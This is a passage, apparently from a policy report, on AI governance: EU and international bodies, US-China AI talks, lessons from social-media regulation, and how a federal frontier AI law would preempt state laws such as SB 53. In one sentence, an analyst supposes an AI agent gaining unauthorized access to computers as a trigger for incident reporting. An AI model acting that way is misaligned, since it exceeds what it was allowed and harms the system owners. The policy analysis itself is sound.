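*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Act excludes systems marketed solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little about the military competition that makes governments reluctant to restrain their AI developers. Staffing may also limit enforcement. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety.

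### Safety institutes, summits and the United Nations

Outside the EU, governments have mostly chosen non-binding cooperation. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists seven jurisdictions with a body for testing advanced AI: Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have run joint tests to compare their methods, and in December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint assessment of OpenAI's o1 model.

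Shared testing methods let governments trust each other's results. But the International Network of AI Safety Institutes cannot require a company to hand over a model, and its members do not have to warn one another. The members renamed it in late 2025, replacing "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science".

The international summits have a more mixed record. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. The United States and Britain refused to sign the main declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Seoul promises had no enforcement, but they gave legislators a starting point, and SB 53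 later required large developers to publish similar frameworks.

The Bletchley summit also led to the closest thing so far to an IPCC for AI. Governments there asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on AI safety, and the first full edition appeared about 14 months later, in January 2025. An international panel can evidently work faster than the IPCC, which usually takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment.

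The UN General Assembly created a second scientific body in August 2025, an independent panel of 40 experts that is to report every year. It also set up a yearly dialogue among governments, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI or can regulate companies. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two countries with the most advanced AI industries therefore disagree about whether the UN should set rules.

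### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their May 2026 summit, and the two countries' officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the leaders agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the new dialogue would meet by November.

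The announcement left out most of the details the channel would need to work. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), it gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Bessent described broader aims on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He had also mentioned future talks on uncontrollable AI agents and on keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities from terrorists and other groups.

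Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this promise. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. There appears to be no public report that the dialogue itself met in November. The leaders' next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

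Even a well-defined channel would depend on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require major companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus more narrowly on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

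The federal government has no general legal right to such reports today. Congress could require reports to a federal office and allow that office to warn foreign governments. The law should specify which details the office must withhold, since a recipient could learn to use a hacking method from a useful warning about it.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that the present relationship allows. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. He still sees value in talks that help each side understand the risks. An incident channel needs less trust than a limit on training because both countries gain from learning quickly that an attack was an accident.

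### Objections and replies

International rules take a long time to make. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. A global agreement would probably take longer, because EU governments already shared a parliament and a court.

Governments can update a treaty's technical rules as technology changes without renegotiating the whole treaty. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt a new technical standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member countries object. An AI treaty could put its main duties in the text and its testing methods in annexes that experts update in the same way.

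Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied differently in September 2026. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for the others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators who already knew the models could later supply evidence to an international body. The second step is harder because companies that agree to slow down together may need protection from antitrust law. The third requires government participation, and Amodei can't compel the United States or China to take part.

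President Trump rejects much of the idea on grounds of sovereignty. At the Shenzhen summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Americans would have less control over a rule that an international council could change by majority vote. But certification lets each legislature write its own law, and the United States could refuse to join. If it did, American developers that sell in Europe would still face EU regulation, on which Americans have no vote.

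Verification is the hardest technical problem. Ho and colleagues concede that adequate monitoring would be very difficult between major geopolitical rivals, although they may share an interest in safe systems. The paper cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would miss it. This weakens the case for inspection as a permanent solution, but inspectors could still watch the newest and most capable models, which need the most computing power.

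Finally, an international system could protect the countries and companies that are already ahead. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty let five countries keep their weapons while the other members promised not to build any, and India never joined. A ban on chip sales to uncertified countries could similarly leave poorer ones dependent on American or Chinese models. Ho and colleagues suggest a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would give such countries access to advanced systems, though they recognize that these could be misused.

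Excluded countries may also be able to turn to China. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, in July 2026. If China could supply them with chips and models, a club led by Washington would have less to threaten them with, so it would have to offer them more to join.

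## Whether to act before a higher level does: the record of social media

A federal agency or an international body would take years to set up, so state legislators have to decide whether to act in the meantime. Many supporters of early action point to social media, arguing that Congress waited until the harm to children was entrenched and that states should not let the same thing happen with AI.

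Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, used this argument against the June 2026 House draft, which would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes him calling state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argues that Congress is again waiting for documented harm, Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). According to Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year preemption. MeriTalk reports that Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported the draft when it was released, warning that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the country fall behind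 China.

Carson is right that Congress was slow. But it had passed two important internet laws in the 1990s, before Facebook existed, and one of them limited what states could do later.

### What Congress did

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, and states from imposing liability inconsistent with this rule. Congress had message boards in mind, but judges later applied the law to companies whose software recommends posts to billions of people.

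Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998. A website's operator must get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13, if the site is aimed at children or the operator knows the child's age. The law does not protect teenagers or cover features that keep children scrolling for hours.

Facebook started in 2004. The FTC had no federal social media law to enforce, so it relied on its general authority over deceptive practices. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and a 2012 order required the company to hire an outside firm to assess its privacy controls every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers found in 2017 that the controls were working effectively, even though Facebook had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of its users. In 2019 the FTC imposed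 a $5 billion penalty for violations of the 2012 order, about 9% of Facebook's revenue the previous year. An AI law that relies on audits could fail in the same way if auditors do not learn about incidents the company already knows about.

In 2022 two senators introduced a broader bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). It would require platforms to design features with reasonable care to prevent harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Civil liberties groups object that platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid liability.

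The House passed its own version in June 2026. It replaces the duty of care with a requirement to have reasonable policies on a shorter list of harms (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who co-wrote KOSA, called this version "dead in the Senate", according to SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*.

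Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* reports that a Senate committee approved a version with the duty of care in August, but Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent on 30 September. In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate version. Both versions will lapse if the two chambers do not agree before this Congress ends in early January.

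In June 2026 the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing KOSA and other online safety measures, as Stan reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). States could therefore lose power over AI in exchange for laws on a different subject. Neither current version of KOSA would override more protective state laws. The House dropped a broader preemption clause after state legislators, attorneys general and safety advocates criticized the earlier bill.

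### How state laws fared in court

One of the most effective state laws on face recognition was an early one. In 2008 Illinois required companies to get consent before scanning a person's face, and let individuals sue companies that didn't. Facebook began suggesting names for faces in users' photos about two years later. In 2021 it paid $650 million to settle a case under the Illinois law, and later that year it announced that it would shut down the feature.

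Texas has a similar law from 2009, but only the attorney general can enforce it, and none did so until 2022, when the state sued Meta. The suit ended in a $1.4 billion settlement, as Lathan reported in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta must cough up a record $1.4 billion* (2024). If a state gives one office sole power to enforce an AI law, the law may go unused for years.

Laws on what children see online have had more trouble. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged many of them under the First Amendment:

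- *NetChoice v. Bonta* is the name of two separate cases about California laws. One concerns a 2022 law on designing services for children, which includes the risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024. A district judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025. The other concerns a 2024 law that restricts personalized feeds for minors. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of that law stand, but blocked a rule on hiding the number of likes.
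- *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws covered. The majority also said that choosing and arranging posts for a feed can be protected expression.
- *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) upheld a Texas law that makes pornography websites check users' ages. The Supreme Court reasoned that states may already keep such material from minors, and that the burden on adults was incidental.

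The Texas decision does not settle whether states can require age checks on ordinary social media. Federal judges struck down such laws in Arkansas and Ohio in 2025. The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law while a legal challenge to it continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

A state could reduce this risk by enacting several narrow duties instead of one broad code. When the Ninth Circuit blocked California's rule on likes, the state kept its restrictions on feeds.

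### What states and families won from Meta

States achieved more by suing under existing consumer protection laws. Section 230 protects a company from many suits over users' posts, but the states sued Meta over its own product design and its statements about safety, as a law scholar explains in DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*.

The process was slow. The Wall Street Journal reported on Meta's internal research in 2021, 29 states sued in 2023, and the trial began in August 2026. It ended about a week later, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17 billion over ten years, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal with the 29 states the same day. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico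 $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) puts the total at $18 billion, with only New Mexico and Florida outside the deal.

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the changes Meta must make. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must stop showing these users how many likes a post has. It must also accept an independent auditor who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The states obtained the restriction on likes through the settlement after the Ninth Circuit had blocked California from imposing it by statute.

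The settlement also has limits. The annual payment of $1.7 billion is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The deal sets no legal precedent and does not bind Meta's competitors. According to Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, the time limit will fall to one hour only if other platforms accept similar terms, and Meta will withhold $5.3 billion unless TikTok and YouTube also settle with the states. The attorneys general acknowledged that the settlement was limited when they asked Congress to pass KOSA.

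Private lawsuits are also producing results. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded a young woman $6 million against Meta and YouTube. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), but the companies plan to appeal. Meta settled with two more teenagers before a second trial, and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled in early November (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*). About 9,800 cases are still pending.

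New Mexico refused to join the national settlement and has been awarded far more. The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* describes two cases. In one, about young users' safety, the state won $375 million in penalties and $567 million for a teen mental health fund. In the other, a judge ordered Meta in October to pay $25 billion for misleading users about privacy. Meta is challenging the awards.

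The award was so large because the jury counted each misleading statement once for every user or resident in its audience, which produced more than 43 million violations. State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each. The judge found that more than $219 billion was warranted, then reduced it to $25 billion. A state with less than 1% of the country's population therefore won an award larger than the settlement with nearly all the other states. If a state AI law penalizes false safety statements at $1 million per violation, it should specify whether a false document counts as one violation or as one for every reader.

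### What happened abroad

The European Union, Britain and Australia all passed national or EU-wide laws while KOSA was stuck in Congress.

| Law | First proposed | Main duties in force | Maximum fine | Early enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | December 2020 | August 2023 for the largest platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover | €120 million fine on X in December 2025 |
| UK Online Safety Act | April 2019 | March and July 2025 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | £20,000 fine on the forum 4chan in October 2025; £1 million on a pornography company that December |
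| Australian under-16 limit | Bill in November 2024 | December 2025 | A$49.5 million | Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026 |

Australia moved fastest because it imposed one narrow duty, which requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The duty does nothing to make the platforms safer for a 17-year-old. Britain's law covers many kinds of illegal and harmful content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, had to consult on detailed codes before it could enforce the main duties. The European Commission issued the first fine under the EU act two years after it opened its investigation of X.

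None of these governments had to satisfy the First Amendment, which partly explains why they could legislate when Congress did not. Yet all three acted more than a decade after Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. Congressional deadlock is therefore not the only cause of delay, and moving a decision to another level of government does not by itself prevent it.

American children also gained less from the foreign laws than one might expect from the Brussels effect, because a platform can easily switch on a different feed or an age check for one country. Frontier developers cannot as easily vary a model's training by country, so an American state has a somewhat better chance of benefiting from European AI rules. But European regulators cannot share an incident report with California if the developer never filed one.

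### How far the analogy holds

Social media rules came slowly because of free-speech law, the way the harm was spread, and disagreement about what caused it. Each applies differently to frontier AI.

Speech protection should be a smaller obstacle for frontier AI laws than for social media laws. Most social media laws affect which posts people can see, while a frontier safety law can require a company to guard its model weights or test a model for help with bioweapons. Compelled public disclosures still raise First Amendment questions, but a confidential report about a stolen model is very different from a restriction on a teenager's feed. Courts have not settled how far Section 230 protects AI developers, but it may protect them less than social media companies because a chatbot generates its own answers instead of passing on another user's post.

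The two cases differ more in the kind of harm. Social media may have done a small amount of damage to each of millions of children, so no single event forced Congress to respond. The statutes on catastrophic risk address a single large event, after which Congress might act quickly. It created the Transportation Security Administration ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But even a fast response comes too late for a disaster's victims, so this difference strengthens the case for acting early.

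It also weakens the case for relying on lawsuits, which is how states achieved the most against Meta. Meta can pay $17 billion, but if an AI company worth $50 billion caused a $500 billion disaster, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses. A settlement can also change a social media feed for future teenage users, but nobody can recall model weights once copies have spread.

Scientists still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. In 2023 a National Academies of Sciences committee found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, although it did find potential for harm. Cause and effect may be easier to establish after an AI incident, since investigators can often trace a cyberattack through computer logs. Before a catastrophe, however, the dispute is about how likely one is, and there are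 no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate that. A legislator can reasonably accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still doubt that a particular state rule would reduce the danger.

Congress can also act quickly. In 2024 it took about seven weeks to introduce and pass a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban. Members presented the app as a national security threat, and frontier AI is closer to that kind of threat than teenage depression is. The FRONTIER Act also came less than four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas KOSA's sponsors introduced it 18 years after Facebook began. But passing the TikTok law was not enough, because President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it even though the Supreme Court had upheld it.

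The comparison supports early state duties to collect information and secure models, but gives much less support to a state training standard. It also shows the risk of Congress preempting state rules without replacing them. Section 230 limited platforms' liability under state law in 1996, and 30 years later Congress still has not imposed a general duty of care on them.

### Early rules aimed at the wrong target

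Section 230 is also a warning against acting early. Legislators wrote it before they could see what the industry would become, and companies then built their businesses around it, which made it hard to change.

COPPA had a similar problem. Getting a parent's consent is expensive, so Facebook and other services banned children under 13, and many children lied about their age. In a 2011 study, danah boyd and colleagues found that many parents knew their underage children were on Facebook and had helped them join. The law gave companies a reason not to know who their youngest users were. It also focused on data collection, while the later lawsuits were mostly about design.

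States also made mistakes. In 2023 Utah became the first state to require parental consent for minors' social media accounts. It replaced that law the following year, before its main requirements took effect, and a judge then blocked the replacement. Florida and Texas spent years defending laws on political bias in content moderation, which did nothing to make children safer.

Frontier AI laws could repeat these errors. A threshold of 10^26 operations may exclude a dangerous model that needs less computation, just as COPPA's age limit excluded 14-year-olds. Developers might also avoid looking for evidence they would have to report. Drafters can counter this by requiring certain tests regardless of what developers expect to find.

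### When acting early is worth the cost

The net benefit of a state law can depend on how soon Congress replaces it. Suppose a state reporting law costs $30 million to set up, including companies' expenses, and then costs $40 million a year while preventing $60 million a year of expected damage. After the setup, it would yield a net gain of $20 million a year until a federal law replaced it.

If Congress has a chance *p* of passing that law each year, the average wait is 1/*p* years. Acting early pays when 20/*p* is greater than 30, which means *p* is below two-thirds. At a 25% chance, the average wait is four years and the expected gain is $50 million, which is $80 million minus the $30 million set-up cost.

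KOSA's five years without enactment suggest a figure well below two-thirds. The next Congress could be more active. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers and that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. But President Trump can veto a bill, and Democrats would need Republican votes in both chambers to override him.

The calculation assumes that the state law ends when the federal one begins. If companies have to obey both and the state law no longer adds protection, complying with it wastes $40 million a year. Fifteen months of overlap would cancel the expected gain.

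### A checklist for acting early

1. Name the gap. The bill's findings should identify a harm that existing law does not cover, such as a model that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone. If the attorney general can already sue over the conduct, more investigators may help more than a new statute.

2. Start with duties that are easy to reverse. A company can stop filing reports the day after a repeal, but it cannot recover a year it lost to a ban on training. Reports, record-keeping, whistleblower protection and security for model weights should therefore come before limits on training or release. An emergency halt should expire within days unless a court or a higher authority extends it.

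3. Set a review date and decide now what the review will measure. After two years, the office could publish the number of reports, the incidents it learned about elsewhere, the false alarms and the cost to developers. Expensive duties should lapse after about four years unless legislators renew them. Cheap reporting duties should continue by default, so that opponents cannot end them merely by delaying a vote.

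4. Recognize later federal rules one duty at a time. SB 53 already allows this for incident reports, as long as the federal rule is at least as strict. A federal reporting rule should not switch off a state audit. Recognition should begin when the federal duty takes effect and end if the federal government stops enforcing it. The TikTok case shows why the date of enactment is not enough.

5. Keep the duties separate. If a court blocks a public risk assessment, the confidential incident reports should survive. The statute should say so and give each duty its own legal basis.

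6. Define a violation and cap the total penalty. The cap could be a share of revenue, which would prevent a calculation like New Mexico's while still deterring the largest companies.

7. Provide a second enforcer. Another public office, or people who suffer direct harm, could sue if the attorney general does not act within a set time. Texas's unused face-recognition law is a reason to put this in the first version of the bill.

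## Writing the clause that divides federal from state power

If Congress passes a frontier AI law, a few pages of it will decide what happens to SB 53 and the other state statutes. Whoever drafts those pages has four choices to make:

1. Which activities the clause covers. It could cover everything to do with AI, only the building of models, or only certain duties such as incident reporting.
2. Whether it is a floor or a ceiling.
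3. How long it lasts. An end date makes Congress return to the subject, but until then states may be unable to respond to new risks.
4. Which state laws it saves. A savings clause lists laws that survive even if they seem to fall within the ban. Most proposals save "generally applicable" laws, such as the law of fraud, which treat AI like any other technology.

### From a moratorium to a floor

The moratorium that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove in July 2025 had the widest scope. In *AI Federalism* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, describes it as a ban on virtually all state rules aimed at AI. Its supporters softened it as the vote approached but never added a federal safety rule. They renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted generally applicable laws, cut the term from ten years to five and tied it to new broadband money.

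That November, Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, who instead wanted Congress to create national protections "as a regulatory floor". The attempt failed, and President Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws in December.

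On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that, according to Broadband Breakfast, sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". A drafter can take a general direction from that phrase but would still have to make all four choices.

Obernolte and Trahan proposed the first detailed compromise in June, in section 121 of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before deployment, including setting training goals, adjusting the weights and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy. States would have kept their general laws, common-law remedies and rules on what happens after deployment.

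The ban would have ended after three years, along with the federal audits and, according to Broadband Breakfast, the federal transparency duties. If Congress had not renewed the law, developers would have lost their protection from state rules on the same day the public lost the federal rules, which would have given both sides a reason to negotiate.

In July, Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act replaced "development" with a list of three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Its ban on state rules has no end date. Doug Fiefia complained of the June draft that three years is "a lifetime in AI", and his objection applies more strongly to a permanent ban.

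Trahan's outline of 19 November would replace the ban on state rules with a federal minimum that states could exceed. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

| Text | Activities covered | Floor or ceiling | Duration | Main state laws saved |
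|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all regulation of AI | Ceiling, with no federal rules | Ten years, later five | Generally applicable laws, added later |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Development of any AI model | Ceiling | Three years | General laws, common-law remedies, rules on deployed models |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits, incident reports | Ceiling | No end date | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, state procurement |
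| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Subjects of the revised bill | Floor | Full text not yet public | State laws that protect people more than the bill does |

### "AI development" or "AI model development"

The June clause set off a dispute about a single word. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft's federal duties the best framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the draft would do more harm than good because its preemption was too broad.

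No existing preemption law contains the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have little to guide them. They could ask whether a state law's text names model development, which is how Bullock reads "expressly regulates" in the federal spam law, or they could ask what the state law does in practice. Bullock expects judges to use the second test, citing *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). In that case, federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, so federal law displaced it.

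By the same reasoning, the draft could displace a state chatbot law that companies could obey only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace AB 2013, California's law on training data. He says the same of Colorado's new law on automated decisions and of a Texas law that, among other things, forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He is less sure about chatbot laws that protect children.

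The newsletter Out of Control replied that Bullock had dropped the word "model", which the draft defines as a set of learned weights. The draft treats building an AI system on someone else's model, such as a homework app, as deployment, although many state laws would call the company that builds it a developer. The newsletter therefore expects most state AI law to survive. Colorado's duties fall mainly on companies that make decision software, few of which train models. Texas does not let its attorney general seek penalties over an undeployed system. The newsletter concedes that the draft would preempt AB 2013 and some California privacy rules on training decision software.

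The newsletter reads the text more accurately than Bullock does. He quotes the full phrase once, then shortens it to "AI development", so his list of laws the clause would override is too long. But the word "model" narrows the clause less than the newsletter suggests. The draft covers "any" model, however small, and anyone who fine-tunes an existing model counts as the developer of the new version. If a start-up adapted a free model to give therapy, state rules aimed at the adaptation would not apply until the start-up released the result, and the draft's federal duties would not apply to it at all.

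Bullock would still object to the ban if the missing word were added. He worries most about laws that states have not yet written, because the ban would have covered 2027 to 2029, when models may be far more dangerous. He would accept a one-for-one exchange, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replace state rules on the same subjects. Obernolte and Trahan moved towards that exchange in the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser, who had concerns about the June draft, praised the bill's "narrower preemption" in an endorsement carried by Capitol Releases.

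### Three state laws under each clause

The practical differences are easiest to see with three existing laws: SB 53, AB 2013 and Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public.

| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework duty falls; courts decide on duties after deployment | Disclosure and incident duties probably fall; whistleblower protection survives | Stricter parts survive |
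| AB 2013 | Falls | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |

#### SB 53

Even informed readers disagreed about what the June draft would do to SB 53. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalize the state frontier AI laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that it would not override them. Trahan's office is right about safety frameworks, because a framework sets out how a company decides whether a model is safe to release, and the draft lists that decision as part of development.

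It is less clear whether the draft would preempt SB 53's other duties, because it preserves state rules on activities "upon or after" deployment. California could argue that this exception covers the report a developer publishes when it releases a model, and reports of later incidents. It could even argue that the exception covers summaries of risk from internal use, because Section 121 defines deployment as making a model available for use, without specifying that the user must be outside the company.

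Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bars "new substantive obligations", but "new" has at least two plausible meanings. It could mean obligations that states create after the bill passes, in which case California's SB 53 would survive but Utah could not copy it. Or it could mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, in which case California could keep enforcing any duty that matched a federal one. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws section 9 targets. That suggests the bill is meant to displace SB 53, but judges start with the text. Deleting "new", or adding a date, would avoid a lawsuit over what the word means.

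Under a federal floor, which state rules survive depends on whether a court compares whole laws or individual duties. The incident-reporting duty in California's SB 53 is weaker than the federal bill's, which has a shorter deadline and covers a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. If a court found all of SB 53 "less protective" for that reason, California would also lose the parts that are stricter than the federal bill.

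Suppose a developer has $600 million in yearly revenue and has spent $900 million on AI development over three years. It counts as a large developer under SB 53, so it must publish a framework. The FRONTIER Act does not require one from this company, because its definition of a large developer starts at $1 billion in spending. Only California's rule makes the company publish a framework, and a clause that compares state and federal law duty by duty would keep that rule in force.

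If federal law preempts California's weaker reporting duty, the state's emergency office may stop receiving reports. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports, but it does not mention emergency agencies. Adding a sentence that allows states to require a copy of the federal report would solve this.

#### AB 2013

Bullock, his critic and Trahan's office all think the June draft would displace AB 2013, but the FRONTIER Act probably would not. It covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk, while AB 2013 requires summaries of training data regardless of that risk. A floor limited to the same subjects would not displace AB 2013 either. The greater threat to the law is xAI's free-speech case.

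#### Idaho's chatbot law

Idaho law requires chatbot operators to make certain disclosures, have a protocol for users with suicidal thoughts and take extra measures for minors. *Out of Control* notes that a company can do all this with filters, age settings and human review, without changing the model. The law also protects a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot breaks the rules.

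The case is harder if a company trains its own model and finds that filters alone do not satisfy the state law. Under the June draft, a court applying Bullock's practical test might then treat that law as regulation of model development. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by preserving laws that protect minors from harm caused by AI.

That exception does not cover adults, and the bill defines incident reporting broadly. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they are catastrophic. A 2025 California law will require companion chatbot operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they refer users to crisis services. A developer that runs its own chatbot could argue that the bill forbids this requirement as incident reporting. Limiting the definition to catastrophic risk would remove that argument.

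#### What section 9 leaves out

More surprisingly, none of the three subjects in Section 9 clearly covers a state rule on how to train a model or a state emergency order to withdraw one. The auditing subject would cover a state licence for frontier models, because it includes any approval that a developer must obtain before release. The bill makes its own emergency procedure exclusive, but only for federal officials. Developers would argue that a state order obstructed the federal scheme, and they might win, but the clause would not settle the question.

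As introduced, the bill would therefore block the state rules that do least harm to people elsewhere, such as a duty to publish a framework, but leave unclear whether states could set training standards, which affect users in every state. A federal floor would be worse in one respect, because it would protect a strict state training standard as long as it counted as more protective. Neither version of the clause gives training standards the separate treatment they need.

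### What earlier technologies suggest

Bullock and Fu and Phillips-Robins both looked at how Congress divided power over earlier technologies. They give similar advice, which is to decide on a federal rule first and then displace only the state laws on the same subject.

Dividing authority over aviation between the federal government and the states took decades. Congress created a federal agency to control the airspace in 1958, after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft, but did not bar states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services" until 1978. States kept their rules on zoning near airports and liability for damaged luggage. Authority over noise was harder to assign because noise affected both interstate travel and the people living under the flight path. Courts, agencies and legislatures worked out an answer as jets and airports grew.

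The right level of government to regulate electricity changed along with the technology. In the 1880s a power station could serve only customers within a few miles, so cities regulated it. Alternating current allowed longer lines, and states began to take over in 1907. Courts then struck down state rules on sales across state lines. In 1935 Congress gave a federal commission power over interstate transmission and wholesale prices, and left retail sales to the states. Bullock remarks that an early moratorium on state electricity law would have left the federal government to license electricians.

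Since 1976, federal law has barred states from imposing medical device requirements that differ from the federal ones. The Supreme Court has tied the strength of this preemption to how closely the FDA examined the product. It let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an older one (*Medtronic v. Lohr*, 1996), but blocked a suit over a catheter that had passed a full safety review (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008). By analogy, a federal duty to publish an AI safety plan would justify much less preemption than a federal licence based on thorough testing.

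#### How far the history supports the advice

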